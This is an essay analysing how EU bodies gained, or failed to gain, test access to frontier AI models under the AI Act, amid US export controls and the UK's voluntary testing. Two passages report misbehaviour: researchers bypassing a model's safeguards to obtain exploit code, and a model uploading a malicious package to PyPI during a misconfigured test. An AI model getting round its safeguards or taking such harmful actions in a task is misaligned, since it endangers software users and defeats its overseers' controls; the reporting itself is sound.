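When the AI Office evaluates a model under Article 92, it sets the terms, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. A developer that grants access voluntarily can choose the version, the duration and the confidentiality terms, and it can end the arrangement without breaking the Act.

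Voluntary access still has advantages for officials. It can begin before a model is on sale, and it works for a model that never reaches the EU market. The AI Office also doesn't have to meet the conditions for an evaluation under Article 92.

Anthropic gave ENISA access to its model, but ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and the powers in Article 92 belong to the Commission. ENISA can use its tests to warn hospitals or software companies about what attackers may soon be able to do. Its agreement with Anthropic would determine whether it could also pass the results to the AI Office as evidence of a breach.

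### The talks in spring 2026

In May, while the Commission was still meeting Anthropic, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber without being pressed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that Regnier compared the two companies at a press briefing on 11 May. He called the exchanges with Anthropic good but would not speculate about access. He avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had refused a formal request.

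OpenAI's offer was also less settled than some reports suggested. Schaefer wrote that the company was sharing the model with the AI Office, along with security briefings by its engineers. But Regnier said that talks were continuing and the Commission had not decided who would receive access. The candidates were ENISA, the AI Office and DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department.

Anthropic may have doubted the AI Office as a tester. Harry Law, the Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that the Office was "an unknown quantity", while the UK's AISI had a proven record. The White House's opposition to wider access would have been an obstacle even if Anthropic had trusted the Office.

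In late May, after EU lobbying, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement in early June. But Bloomberg reports that the two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of access, so the June agreement probably settled little beyond the principle that ENISA should have it.

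### The US export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring an export licence for both. The department did not publish the letter as a regulation, and the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The best evidence of the letter's contents is Anthropic's statement, lawyers' analyses and reporting by Reuters, which obtained a copy.

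Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, even a foreign employee at its US offices. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

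The department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it novel both to control a model itself and to treat remote access as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet, without receiving its code or technology, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory powers.

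The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another account, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If that account is right, the US government was objecting to the kind of foreign access ENISA wanted, and better safeguards on Fable would not have resolved the objection.

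On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners.

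The licence requirement had apparently gone, but Anthropic was still waiting for the government's agreement before it gave foreign institutions Mythos 5. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models and kept it secret. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, had called the arrangement de facto licensing in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, noting that OpenAI had limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the order against Anthropic. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal website Lawfare, that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

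### Mythos 5 without Mythos 5.1

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but Regnier said that ENISA would not receive it. ENISA had already obtained OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

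Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* reports a wait of about a week after launch for Astra. It also describes the Mythos tests as an early use of the AI Act's powers, which is doubtful because Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Commission's new powers may still have helped in the last weeks of the talks, since Anthropic knew that after 2 August a refusal could lead to a formal demand.

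ENISA can still learn from tests how the older model, Mythos 5, finds flaws and which defences slow it down, and much of this should apply to Mythos 5.1. But the agency can't tell from these tests how much more dangerous the newer model is, which it would most need to know when warning companies about the newest threat.

### When US law forbids what Article 92 requires

Suppose the AI Office had formally demanded access to Mythos 5 in August, when Fable 5 was on sale worldwide, and the US licence requirement had still applied to Mythos. Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands under EU and US law only if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 counted as one model, so that Article 92 applied to both.

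US law would forbid Anthropic from complying without a licence. A wilful breach of US export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison, whereas the AI Act provides only for fines on the company. Running the tests on a server in Ireland would not remove the need for a licence if the order, like the June letter, also covered re-exports and transfers within a country.

Anthropic would first have to look for a way to obey both laws. It could apply for a licence. It could also offer to have American staff run the Commission's tests in the United States and send the results to Brussels, though results containing working exploits might need a licence themselves. Or the Commission could appoint American experts to do the evaluation, if US officials did not regard them as acting for a foreign government. All of these options would give the AI Office less control than Article 92 intends, but more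 information than a refusal would.

The AI Act contains no exception for foreign law, so if the US government refused a licence, Anthropic would have to argue that it was not at fault or that a fine would be disproportionate. Two EU court judgments on similar conflicts in other fields suggest how the courts might approach this one.

In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with an Iranian bank under US sanctions, although an EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with some of those sanctions. The CJEU required the national court to weigh the aims of the regulation against the losses that Telekom risked in the United States. The CJEU also considered it relevant that Telekom had not asked the Commission for permission to comply. By analogy, Anthropic would be in a much better position if it had applied for a US licence and promptly told the AI Office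 that the US had refused it.

The other judgment is *Wood Pulp*. American producers had argued that EU competition law conflicted with a US statute on export cartels. The CJEU found no contradiction, because the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them. A company that refuses access at the White House's request, without a binding order, is in a similar position. It may have good reasons to comply, but US law does not force it to. The secrecy of the US framework makes it harder to judge whether a company was legally bound, and the AI Office could reasonably ask it to show which rule prevented it from cooperating.

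If there was a binding order and Anthropic had tried to obtain a licence, a court would probably cancel or greatly reduce any fine. The Commission would still not have tested Mythos 5. It could consider asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the Union, but European customers would then lose that model because Anthropic could not hand over a different one. The Commission would also have to show that the withdrawal was necessary, and without the evaluation it would have little evidence of the danger.

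If no version of the model is on the Union market, EU law does not require the developer to give access, so there is no conflict of laws. The developer could refuse access even with a US licence.

### The UK's access without powers

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot compel them to cooperate. It still published its test results for Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement. Two days later, the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the danger and what they should do, as Farrell describes. No EU body could give European companies comparable first-hand advice in April.

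In April, neither the UK nor the Commission could enforce rules on general-purpose models, so both relied on developers' goodwill. The UK's lack of legal powers therefore can't explain the whole difference. The UK had set up its institute in 2023, paid technical experts up to twice normal civil service salaries and built relationships with the developers. The UK's inability to fine the companies may have made them more willing to share an unreleased model, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the institute's reputation.

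In September, Anthropic did not give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US officials had tested them. A US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Britain lost access to the newest Mythos model at the same time as the EU, although the two had approached Anthropic in very different ways.

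The US government changed its mind within weeks. On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its access to leading models before release. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about it.

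Early access gave the UK knowledge when it was most valuable, before attackers had similar tools. The EU's powers have so far mainly given it answers to questions. The AI Office could require OpenAI and Anthropic to explain their testing incidents and how outside experts test their models, which AISI could only request. If AISI finds a model too dangerous, it can advise the developer and warn the public, whereas the Commission can also request mitigation and impose fines. The EU would benefit from having both early access and enforcement powers, but a developer may be less open with a tester that can use the results against it.

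### The security risk of giving regulators access

At the May briefing, a Politico journalist asked Regnier how the Commission would prevent its own staff or systems from letting a model like Mythos fall into the wrong hands. Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

The worry is reasonable because EU institutions are a target and intruders can get in. The Commission confirmed on 19 November that attackers had used AI tools against EU systems in October, as Báo Quảng Ninh's *EU xác nhận bị tấn công mạng bằng trí tuệ nhân tạo* reports. It had detected the attack on 22 October, and some applications were still offline four weeks later. The Commission had found no evidence of a leak affecting all its staff, and the attack is not known to have involved any AI model held by the EU.

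The danger that access adds depends on its form. A tester who sends requests to a model on the developer's servers never holds the parameters, and the developer can cut off a stolen account. If the AI Office obtained the parameters, as the Commission's implementing regulation allows, a thief could copy the model. Developers must switch off logs during a test, which protects the Commission's methods but makes it harder for developers to notice that someone else is using the account.

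Testing can also cause harm even if nobody steals the model. Punto Informatico reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, during one of Anthropic's own misconfigured tests. A public agency with less experience could make a similar mistake. The best precaution is probably for officials to test on the developer's servers by default and ask for the model's parameters only when they can't answer a particular question otherwise. Anthropic had already admitted around 200 organisations to Project Glasswing by June, so an additional careful tester would add relatively little risk.

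### Building a testing team in Brussels

Farrell proposes that the Commission copy the UK's recruitment methods. The AI Office renews its technology specialists' contracts each year for at most six years, which is unattractive to people who could earn far more at AI companies. He suggests giving them permanent contracts and a direct channel to the Commission's leadership. The EU has also announced a €9 million tender for outside evaluations.

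ENISA has begun some of the work. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that in October the agency was testing how well models from the French company Mistral could find, repair and exploit flaws. The tests give its staff practice with a developer in the Union, whatever the US government decides.

The main objection to the proposal is that a skilled team can only test the models it receives. Mistral's models are well behind the leading American ones, and experience with them does not replace access to Mythos 5.1. The proposal is still worth pursuing, because developers hesitate to give their most dangerous models to testers without a track record, and the AI Office can only build one by testing. The AI Office and ENISA would also waste effort if they competed for the same few specialists. A joint team would avoid this, provided the rules made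 clear when its findings could lead to a fine.

### A standing agreement with the United States or Britain

Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other, because commercial contracts did not protect foreign users in June. Their advice was for the UK, but the argument applies equally to the EU. An agreement with the US could list the European bodies entitled to test new models and set a deadline for the US review.

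An agreement would be valuable only if the US government kept to it. Between June and October it blocked foreign access, eased the restrictions, asked companies to withhold models from a close ally and then reversed that decision. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. He might also want the EU to enforce its technology laws less strictly in return for an agreement, which would weaken the powers that distinguish the EU from the UK.

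An agreement with Britain looks easier. In April, the then technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the UK would work on AI security with countries such as France and Germany, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI could share its testing methods and train European staff without asking anyone's permission. Sharing test results would be harder. Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and some might stop if its confidential findings reached an authority that could fine them. The UK also can't pass on access to the models, and after September it has good reason to avoid upsetting Washington.

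### A duty to grant access before market entry

Farrell's proposal for prior authorisation would go furthest. A developer would have to let European officials test a model with systemic risk before selling it in the Union, much as pharmaceutical companies must get a medicine approved. The AI Office could test without first waiting for incomplete answers or an alert, and the developer would have a strong commercial reason to cooperate.

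However, the duty would not apply to a model that its developer never intended to sell in the Union, the situation that left European officials without Mythos in April. The duty might even make that situation more common, because a developer facing months of tests could launch in the United States first, and European companies would have to wait for a tool that their attackers might already have. A short fixed deadline, after which the developer could sell unless the AI Office objected, would reduce the delay, but the Office would need enough staff to meet it.

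Lawmakers could instead require any company that sells a systemic-risk model in the Union to give the AI Office access to its most capable models, including those it withholds. This would cover Anthropic and OpenAI, which have large European businesses. It would be lawful if the Court of Justice accepted it as a condition of entering the market, as it did with the rule on airlines' emissions. But a US export order could still block access, and companies could then lose their European sales because of a decision they did not make. The law would therefore need an exception for companies that had applied for an export licence and been refused, which would let the US government decide how often the duty applied. The US government would probably also see the rule as a demand for American security technology, and developers might keep more of their models out of Europe while the dispute lasted.
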